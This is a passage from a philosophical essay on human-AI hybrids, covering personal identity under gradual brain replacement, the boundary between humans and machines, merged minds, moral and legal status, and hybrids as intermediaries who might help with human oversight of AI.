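She borrows an example from Robert J. Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake, whose brain condition could kill him, has his mind copied into an android. The android wakes up delighted to have escaped, but Jake also wakes up, still in his old body and still ill. If having the right pattern were enough to be Jake, both of them would be Jake, and so they would be the same person. But one can die while the other lives, so they are two people, and having the pattern is not enough. And if the android isn't Jake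 while the original Jake is alive, it is hard to see how killing the original would make the android Jake.

Philosophers have several answers.

One view is that a person continues as whoever is most closely continuous with him, as long as nobody else has an equal claim. The android would be Jake if the man in the hospital bed had died during the scan. The drawback is that the android's identity depends on whether the man in another room survives.

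Schneider considers also requiring that the pattern follow an unbroken path through space and time. That would rule out scanning and copying but might allow gradual replacement, which produces no second person. However, Thomas Hobbes's 17th-century version of the ship of Theseus puzzle raises a problem for this condition. The crew replaces the ship's planks one by one, and Hobbes asked which ship would be the original if someone had saved the old planks and put them back together. A surgeon who kept each clump of removed neurons alive could in principle do the same with a brain, and then two people would wake up claiming to be the patient.

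Parfit says we should stop asking which of them is Jake, since each has everything that matters in survival. This is the most consistent of the three answers, and Chalmers thinks it is the optimist's best reply. But it leaves practical questions open, such as which of them owns the house, and a dying man may not find it consoling.

Jake's case refutes the simplest form of patternism, but it is a stronger objection to copying than to gradual replacement. Schneider's other argument applies to any large enhancement. If a person is her pattern, a large enough change to the pattern must end her, and patternists have given no principled way to say how large. They can fairly answer that nobody has given one for ordinary life either. Nobody thinks a girl has died by the time she is 60, although she then has few of the memories, and perhaps few of the values, that she had at six.

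Schneider sensibly recommends humility, because nobody knows which theory of survival is correct. Someone who thinks an operation has a one-in-three chance of ending her existence should treat it like surgery with that death rate. Earlier patients' claims to have survived shouldn't reassure her much, because the patients would make the same claims even if the original people had died.

### Changing what the brain does

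Chalmers's arguments about consciousness cover only replacement parts that do exactly what the original neurons did. A perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, so a person who wants to keep pace with AI needs parts that do more than the neurons did, and the arguments don't cover those. Chalmers still thinks it reasonable to believe that a person survives a complete overhaul of her mind if it happens one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage.

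Some changes threaten that continuity more than others. Adding memories is fairly safe, since a woman who can suddenly recall every book she has read still has all the links she had before. Deleting memories is riskier, and changing values may be riskier still, because her values affect what she will choose to change next. If she becomes slightly more ambitious, she may choose an upgrade that makes her more ambitious again, and after many small, voluntary steps end up with a character she would once have found repellent.

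Speeding up a mind seems harmless by comparison. Chalmers admits that his second argument doesn't strictly rule out an effect of speed on experience, because a fast circuit can't be expected to work in a slow brain, but he finds such an effect unlikely. The greater danger is that a fast mind can change a lot in a short time. At 10,000 times human speed, a person would live through about 55 years of thought in a weekend, and her husband might find on Monday that she had changed as much as most people do in a lifetime.

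Kitamura's model of augmented brains assumes that the risk to a person's identity grows with the amount of added brain tissue and is zero for a machine interface. On a psychological theory of identity, this is the wrong measure. An AI component that made most of a person's plans could change that person far more than a large amount of added tissue that did little.

### Ruth's ten operations

Ruth, a judge, has one operation a year from the age of 50. Each replaces a tenth of her original brain, and the surgeons replace the brainstem last because it keeps her breathing. The invented figures in the table show how many of her psychological links survive each operation, as a share of the number that normally hold from one day to the next, and how many still connect her to herself before the first operation. They ignore ordinary ageing.

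| Operation | Change | Original brain left | Links that survive the operation | Links to Ruth at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Exact copies of the old parts | 90%, falling to 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Perfect recall | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | Thinks ten times as fast | 40% | 90% | 86% |
| 7 | An AI component takes over planning | 30% | 80% | 68% |
| 8 | New values | 20% | 65% | 44% |
| 9 | Deletes most memories from before 50 | 10% | 40% | 18% |
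| 10 | Copies the rest to a computer, and the body dies | 0% | 100% | 18% |

If survival requires at least half of the original brain, Ruth dies in the sixth operation. She would notice only that she was thinking faster. A theorist who required only a quarter of the brain would put her death two years later, and there is no obvious way to choose between the two figures.

On the animalist view, she survives the first nine operations because the animal is still alive, even though she loses her values and most of her memories. The tenth operation kills her, although it changes nothing in her mind.

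A psychological theory that uses Parfit's threshold gives the opposite results for the last two operations. She dies in the ninth, when only 40 per cent of her links survive, and the tenth does no further harm. But if the surgeons had spread the ninth operation over two sessions, each preserving about 63 per cent of her links, she would have survived both and ended up with the same mind that the single operation produced. A stricter theory that required enough direct links to Ruth at 50 would put her death in the eighth operation, but it might also imply that many old people are not the same people as the children they once were.

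On Parfit's view, Ruth at 50 has full reason to look forward to the life of the woman who comes out of the fourth operation, and much less reason to look forward to the life of whoever comes out of the ninth. He would not try to pick out one operation as the fatal one.

All these verdicts depend on Ruth staying conscious. If the new parts are conventional digital hardware, integrated information theory implies that her experience begins to shrink with the first operation and that by the end no conscious subject remains who could be Ruth. Parts physically wired like neurons would avoid this problem until the tenth operation, when her mind moves to an ordinary computer. Biological naturalists would doubt that the first four parts were exact copies.

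Perfect recall and faster thought improve a person's abilities while preserving most of her psychological links to her earlier self. Surgeons could even add the new memory without altering her existing brain, which would satisfy those who think survival depends on keeping that brain. But she would then keep the slow biological part that may stop her from competing with machines.

Someone who concludes that Ruth has died may still be glad that her successor exists. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that emulations could help protect people even if they were neither conscious nor the originals. If engineers ever manage to emulate a brain, an emulated judge could oversee AI systems faster than any human could, on behalf of people who had never had an operation. She would only have to judge as Ruth would have. This would not fulfill Ruth's own wish to share in what AI discovers. The engineers would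 also need a copy of Ruth from before the eighth operation, when she still had the values that made people trust her.

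## Whether hybrids blur the boundary between humans and machines

After her tenth operation, Ruth the judge runs on a computer, but her mind still works much like a human mind and she remembers a little of a human life. People tell humans and machines apart by at least seven differences, so whether she is a human or a machine depends on what the question is about.

1. Material. Humans consist of living cells, and most machines consist of metal, plastic and silicon.
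2. Origin. Humans have parents, while engineers design and build machines.
3. Mental architecture. A human mind attends to roughly one thing at a time and lives in one brain. An AI system can run as thousands of identical copies.
4. Consciousness. Humans have experiences, and nobody knows whether any machine does.
5. Values. Humans mostly care about their children, their friends and their standing with others. An AI system pursues whatever its training has led it to pursue.
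6. Moral status. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to kill a person for convenience, and few people worry about switching off a laptop.
7. Legal status. A human can own property, and a machine is property.

So far these differences have gone together, so people have seldom had to say which one they meant. The same was once true of the word "mother". Until doctors could move an egg from one woman to another, the woman who supplied the egg always gave birth to the child. Surrogacy separated the two roles and forced legislatures to choose between them. British law makes the woman who carries the child its legal mother at birth, whoever supplied the egg. Motherhood is still real, but a judge now has to know why someone is asking who the mother is. Hybrids could likewise make the answer to "human or machine?" depend on why someone is asking.

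### One more neuron

The simplest argument that hybrids blur the boundary reuses the neuron-by-neuron reasoning about consciousness, but it shows only that no single neuron marks the border. The argument is that if one more artificial neuron can't turn a human into a machine, someone with no living neurons left is still human. The same reasoning also works in reverse. A wholly artificial brain is a machine, and if adding one living neuron can't change that, an ordinary person is a machine too. The reasoning can't be sound because it supports both conclusions.

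A border can be vague and still separate clear cases. Edmund Burke observed in 1770 that nobody can draw a line between day and night, yet people can tell light from darkness well enough. Philosophers who disagree about dusk still agree that noon is day. Timothy Williamson thinks there is a sharp line between day and night but nobody can know where it is, while others think that "it is night" becomes true by degrees.

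This reply works well for material, because a brain could be 40 per cent silicon with nothing further to settle. It works less well for consciousness. Many philosophers can't see how a being could be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not, since even the faintest pain is a pain. If they are right, experience begins or ends at a definite point in the series, and the difference that people care about most has a sharp border that no test could find. The law often has to draw sharp lines through vague matters, as it does when it sets the voting age at 18 even though people mature gradually.

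### Cyborgs without surgery

Some writers think people crossed this boundary long ago. In *A Cyborg Manifesto*, Haraway (1991) called the distinction between organism and machine "leaky", because late 20th-century machines had blurred the difference between natural and artificial, and between what develops by itself and what is designed. She wrote that everyone was by then a hybrid of machine and organism. She described the cyborg as an ironic political myth, and wrote mainly for socialists and feminists who appealed to nature or to a pure original unity to oppose domination. She argued for "pleasure in the confusion of boundaries and for responsibility in their construction".

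Haraway's argument is a good warning that people have often declared some group closer to nature, or less than fully human, because they gained by it, and that they could do the same to hybrids. But a boundary that people have abused can still mark a real difference, such as the one between a man who speaks through an implant and the decoder he uses. The man can be lonely, and nothing in Haraway's essay suggests that the decoder can be lonely too.

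Andy Clark, who wrote about Otto's notebook with Chalmers, bases a similar claim on how people think. In his Edge essay *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, Clark says that his body is "an electronic virgin", with no chips, implants or pacemaker, but that he is becoming more and more of a cyborg. *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, a First Things review of his later book, quotes his view that the human mind has never stayed inside the body, at least not since people first spoke, which would make merging with AI a continuation of something people have long done.

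A description that fits everyone since the invention of language can't distinguish a woman who writes shopping lists from one whose AI component plans her life. Clark does keep a distinction, though. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes his hypothesis that human thinking extends into the world but remains centred on the organism, whose brain is "currently the most active element". The review then proposes the reverse, a machine whose thinking extends into people. A website that sends blurred photographs to human workers for labelling might be a simple example.

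Clark's hypothesis therefore suggests classifying a hybrid by which part is at its centre. Someone who consults an AI component about her own plans is an extended human. If the component makes the plans and involves her only when a signature is required, "extended machine" fits better. This test preserves the boundary between humans and machines, but the boundary can fall within a single body.

### Frog cells and thermostats

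Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, rejects the boundary between humans and machines on scientific grounds. In 2020 he and his colleagues made xenobots, clumps of frog cells less than a millimetre across that move around by themselves, in shapes evolved by a computer. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin proposed placing every system, living or built, on one scale according to what it takes to change its behaviour. To change what a clock does, someone has to alter its parts. People can reset a thermostat without knowing how it works, train a dog with rewards, and persuade a person with reasons. Hybrids with any mix of living and built parts fit somewhere on this scale, so on Levin's view, asking whether something is "really" a machine doesn't help anyone who has to deal with it.

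Xenobots show that something can be both living and engineered, so what a thing is made of doesn't determine how it originated. The scale is useful for deciding how to treat an unfamiliar system, but it measures only how others can influence that system. Today's chatbots respond to reasons, so they would sit near people on this scale whether or not they feel anything. Humans and machines could therefore be close on this scale and still differ greatly in other ways.

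### What would keep the border in place

If de Garis is right that a hybrid's neurons would do a negligible share of its processing, then the hybrid has crossed the boundary between humans and machines rather than blurred it. Similarly, a woman who moves from France to Japan doesn't blur the difference between the two countries, however slowly she travels. But his argument concerns only the share of processing, and a hybrid that counts as a machine by that measure might still have human values and human parents.

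Biological theories of mind would give the boundary a firmer basis. If only living things can be conscious, as Seth argues, a person and a program differ in kind, however similarly they behave. But this boundary separates living things from everything else, which is awkward for anyone defending a line between humans and machines. A computer made of living neurons might fall on the human side and Ruth on the other.

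Hybrids also begin as human persons. A man with an implant has parents and perhaps children, and he has made promises and run up debts. Replacing parts of his body doesn't change this past or the ties to other people that come with it. Even a perfect imitation of a human would lack such an origin. An AI system has human ancestry of a sort, since it learned from human writing, but that doesn't give it the writers' relationships to other people. Origin is probably the clearest of the seven borders until someone makes a copy, when it becomes unclear whether the copy has the original's past or only a record of it.

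### Five hard cases

The table applies the seven differences to five cases. Some people reject its premise that moral status depends on consciousness and on abilities such as reasoning.

| Case | Material | Origin | Mental architecture | Consciousness | Values | Moral status | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a speech implant | Living, with electrodes | Human | Human | Yes | Human | Person | Person |
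| Person with half an artificial cortex | Mixed | Human | Human, if the new half works like the old | Yes, though perhaps reduced | Human at first, may drift | Person | Person |
| Emulation | Machine | Copied from a human | Human at first | Disputed | Human at first, may drift | Person, if conscious | Probably someone's software |
| AI that uses living neurons | Mixed | Built | Machine | Doubtful now, less so if the tissue grows | Whatever training produces | Little or none now | Property |
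| Several brains joined into one mind | Living, with connections | Human, several times over | New | Yes, in one stream or several | Mixed | At least one person | Unsettled |

A person who speaks through an implant is still clearly human, which should reassure paralysed people who worry that a device makes them less so. Brain emulations and AI systems that use living neurons combine human and machine in nearly opposite ways. An emulation has a human mind in machine material, while the AI system uses human or animal cells to do a machine's job. Anyone who judges by material alone has to consider the cells closer to human than the emulation, and anyone who judges only by the organisation of the mind has to conclude the opposite.

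In 2022 the Melbourne company Cortical Labs and its academic partners reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons, growing on a grid of electrodes, had improved at the video game Pong. The electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells and gave them unpredictable stimulation when they missed. The report described the cells as sentient, in a narrow technical sense, and a group of other scientists objected to the word. The use of human cells is not in itself a reason to think the culture is conscious, since the tissue that surgeons discard every day is also human. Consciousness would be much harder to judge if a company grew a piece of cortex the size of a child's and trained it to write software.

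Each column still has clear cases at both ends. But with hybrids, we can no longer assume that a being on the human side in one column will be on the human side in the others. Whether an emulation can feel pain, whether it can inherit a house and whether it can be trusted with power are questions about three separate columns, and their answers may differ.

### Two people, one mind

Connecting two people's brains raises a different problem. Sotala and Valpola suggest that it would produce one conscious process that could draw on both brains, and they guess that this would take at least millions of connections. They base this on the reverse case, in which surgeons treat epilepsy by cutting the 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. Each half then seems to end up with its own knowledge and attention.

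The evidence from surgery is less clear than it once looked. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two split-brain patients who could respond to objects anywhere in view, in speech or with either hand. They concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness. If they are right, cutting the fibres between the hemispheres doesn't reliably create a second mind, and connecting brains may not reliably merge minds either.

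If two minds could be joined, an economist and a physicist might notice that a puzzle in markets has the same structure as one in heat flow. Neither could have seen this alone or known that their part of it was worth explaining to the other. Merged partners could also be sure of each other's commitment, but they might find out too late that they agreed only on broad goals. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who merge to advance the cause and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

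Joining two brains blurs the boundary between one person and another, but it hardly affects the boundary between humans and machines because the wiring adds very little machinery. If Albert and Bob become a single mind, which Sotala and Valpola call Albob, Albob will remember being both of them. Lawyers would have to decide whether Albob is bound by a contract that only Albert signed, who owes the money if Albob signs a contract and then separates, and whether Albert killed Bob if Bob never agreed to the joining. They would also have to decide whether Albob gets one vote, which would halve the pair's influence, or two, which would let a single mind vote twice.

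If an AI system replaced Bob, both problems would arise together. Albert could no longer identify the human part of the joined mind, just as Albob can't identify the part that is Albert.

### A new evolutionary individual

In 2025, evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether people and AI could merge on a much larger scale without surgery. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the start of their argument. Several times in the history of life, units that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger one, and natural selection began to act on the whole. Single cells formed animals, solitary insects formed colonies, and two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, joined to form complex cells. Rainey and Hochberg argue that growing dependence could combine humans and AI in the same way.

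Rainey and Hochberg imagine a future in which humans would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would be the centre for information. They see early signs of this in everyday life. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), AI systems already influence whom people date and which jobs they get, and people train the systems that then shape their behaviour.

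Dependence alone isn't enough, however. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) explains that combinations of humans and AI would also have to vary, reproduce and pass on their traits as units, and describes three ways this could happen.

- A lasting AI system that never reproduces could change which people have more children. This would alter human evolution without creating families of human-AI pairs.
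- AI systems could reproduce and evolve by themselves, then form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did.
- Parents could hand AI down to their children. The DNA need not change, as long as some reliable rule gives each child a system based on those her parents used.

Rainey (2023) argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that the third route would need little more than copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's.

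Today's AI assistants fail this test. Inheritance requires children to resemble their parents more than they resemble other people, but a company that updates its model changes it for every customer at once, so a girl's assistant resembles her neighbour's as much as her mother's. Models also last only months, while a human generation lasts more than 25 years. A family could hand down its stored conversations and preferences, but selection could act on these only if they affected how many descendants the family had.

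Businesses might become human-machine hybrids sooner than individual people do. Rainey points out that firms compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines, knowledge and decisions were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy the system into a new office and hire new people around it. The new firm would resemble its parent. Competition would favour the combinations of people and AI that spread best, and the people in them would keep their jobs by complying with the system.

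When the two microbes joined, the archaeon's line gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The bacterium's line became the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the position of the mitochondria, and that having invented AI would not protect them. Hochberg is calmer, though his argument offers little comfort to people who value their autonomy. He told the Max Planck Institute that such a transformation would not necessarily be threatening, since in many of life's great transitions the parts lost their autonomy and formed a more stable organisation.

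Even this kind of merger would not erase the difference between its members. After more than a billion years, human mitochondria still have their own DNA, with 37 genes, and are distinguishable under a microscope. The combination also might not have a mind of its own. An oak tree is an evolutionary individual but, as far as anyone knows, does not think. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, therefore treats what would make a human-AI combination a single thinking individual as a separate question. Mitochondria have become extremely numerous, but they don't compete with the nucleus, oversee it or share in its achievements, so joining a larger individual would not by itself give people any of what they hope to gain by keeping pace with AI.

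### Counting equally or counting for more

A being has moral standing if it counts in its own right, and one being has a higher moral status than another if it counts for more. In a 2009 paper Buchanan treated personhood as a threshold. Once someone can reason about what to do and hold others to account, reasoning better doesn't make her count for more, so a professor's life isn't worth more than that of someone who struggles with arithmetic. On this view, a hybrid who still met the threshold would have the same moral status as her neighbours, however brilliant she was and however many artificial parts she had.

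*Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar, 2012) objects that a threshold for moral status need not be the last one. A language school may put everyone with moderate Spanish in the intermediate class despite their differences, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Similarly, all existing people might have equal moral status because they differ only moderately, while a being far beyond the human range would have a higher status. Agar draws on Jeff McMahan, who argues that protection from being sacrificed comes in degrees. It might be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a town, so even a person's protection isn't absolute, and other beings could have stronger protection.

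Suppose, for illustration, that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 others. If each enhanced being counts as ten people, killing an ordinary person becomes permissible to save 100 enhanced beings, while killing an enhanced being is permissible only if it saves at least 10,000 ordinary people. Ordinary people would be less safe even though nothing about them had changed. Douglas (2013) takes this worry seriously in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*. He finds Buchanan's answer inadequate but offers another.

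Buchanan's best challenge is to ask what the higher status would be based on. People can easily imagine faster calculation or a better memory, but it is hard to see why either should make someone count for more. Agar answers that we should expect this difficulty, because anyone who fully understood the higher kind of reasoning could do it and would already have the status. He recommends deferring to sincere beings with better minds, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

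The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because a student who doubts that 0.999… equals 1 can check it: a third is 0.333…, and three thirds are 1. The mathematicians also gain nothing if he agrees. A hybrid who claimed to matter more than her neighbours would benefit if they agreed, and they could not check her claim. Agar also grants that humans' failure to describe a higher status is just as consistent with there being none.

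In any case, he doesn't want such beings to exist. He thinks they would be especially needy, because their needs would take precedence over ours, and nobody has a duty to create them. Not every dramatic enhancement would raise the question. *Weak transhumanism* gives the example of someone whose only enhancement is the ability to run at 100 miles an hour. It also reports an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement could lower a person's status.

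Unenhanced people have a practical reason to defend the threshold, because if status rose with intelligence, a conscious superintelligence would outrank every human and every hybrid. Merging would at best raise people's status, but never to the highest level.

### Birth, death and the law

A child born alive is a legal person, and so is an adult in a coma, so legal personhood doesn't depend on the ability to reason. A hybrid who was born human therefore starts with full rights and keeps them. Companies are legal persons too, so being born isn't a requirement either.

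Philosophers have long distinguished being born human from being a person. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* points out that Thomas Aquinas counted angels and God as persons, and argues that "human being" doesn't name a moral status. Many philosophers base personhood on abilities instead. *The ethics of killing human/great-ape chimeras for their organs*, from a debate about another kind of hybrid, lists autonomy, rationality, self-awareness, language, sociability, moral agency and intentional action. Requiring such abilities could exclude newborn babies and people with severe dementia, while requiring human birth would exclude an emulation that pleaded for its life. A legislature could instead grant personhood to anything that meets either requirement. Nobody would then have to determine how human a hybrid still was, but an AI system with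 the right abilities would also qualify. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws that deny personhood to artificial intelligence.

Partial replacement changes little until it raises the question of whether a person is legally dead. Most American states follow a model law under which a person is dead when either her circulation and breathing or all the functions of her entire brain have irreversibly stopped. Someone whose cortex is half artificial is plainly alive, but someone whose chips had replaced every neuron might be legally dead on a literal reading, even if she could still think and speak. The treatment of artificial hearts suggests that a court would consider her alive, since doctors don't declare a patient dead when they remove his heart and a pump keeps his blood moving.

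Ruth would probably lose in court after her tenth operation. Her body has died, so her house goes to her heirs, and the emulation belongs to whoever owns the computer. On this point the law would match the animalist view of survival.

Courts would also have to decide what counts as damage to a person. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* brings into the debate on rights the view that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. On that view, tearing it up is closer to assault than to vandalism. It is harder to say whether a company injures a customer or just ends her subscription when it switches off a server that had been doing part of her planning.

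Accepting hybrids as human could also weaken oversight of AI. The European Union's AI Act requires that natural persons be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. A hybrid is a natural person, so a bank might satisfy the rule by appointing one whose AI component came from the same supplier as the system she was checking. She would then be relying on the supplier's technology to judge the supplier's own system. To keep people in control, the rule would need to require overseers to be independent of the supplier as well as human.

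### Go-betweens

Hybrids who understood both sides might explain AI systems to ordinary people and speak for those people to the systems. European embassies in Constantinople depended for centuries on similar go-betweens, called dragomans, who interpreted and often negotiated for them. Many came from a few local families that had their own fortunes and connections to protect. Ambassadors who knew no Turkish couldn't tell whether a dragoman had softened a message or sold a secret. In 1669 France began training French boys in the languages of the region.

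Unenhanced people would be in the same position as the ambassadors, except that they couldn't learn the language themselves. They could appoint several hybrids with components from rival suppliers and compare their accounts. This would expose a single hybrid that was lying, but not a bias that all the hybrids shared.

Hybrids are also limited as intermediaries between ordinary people and a superintelligence. A hybrid who stays close to ordinary people may understand the superintelligence only slightly better than they do, and one who understands it well may be nearly as hard to follow as the machine. A chain of hybrids, each a little more enhanced than the last, would make every gap smaller but add places where meaning could be lost. If each of three links preserved 90 per cent of a message, about 73 per cent would arrive.

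Over time, hybrids would probably also become a third group with interests of their own. They would want cheap spare parts, a say over updates, and protection from suppliers, none of which matters to unenhanced people. Those who planned to leave their bodies would want legal rights for software minds, as AI systems might. If their values drifted as Warwick expects, they might find ordinary people's concerns quaint. Haraway, who described cyborgs as the illegitimate offspring of militarism and capitalism, added that such offspring are "often exceedingly unfaithful to their origins". She meant this hopefully, but hybrids could be equally unfaithful to the humans they came from.

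Even as a third party, hybrids could still be useful allies to unenhanced people. If unenhanced people and AI systems ever held equal power, even a small group of hybrids could decide disputes between them, so both sides would have reason to treat the hybrids well. Unenhanced people would gain most from hybrids who expected to be overtaken themselves. A woman whose implant is ten years out of date has the same reason as her unenhanced brother to want laws that protect people whom others have surpassed, though that could change once she can afford a newer implant.
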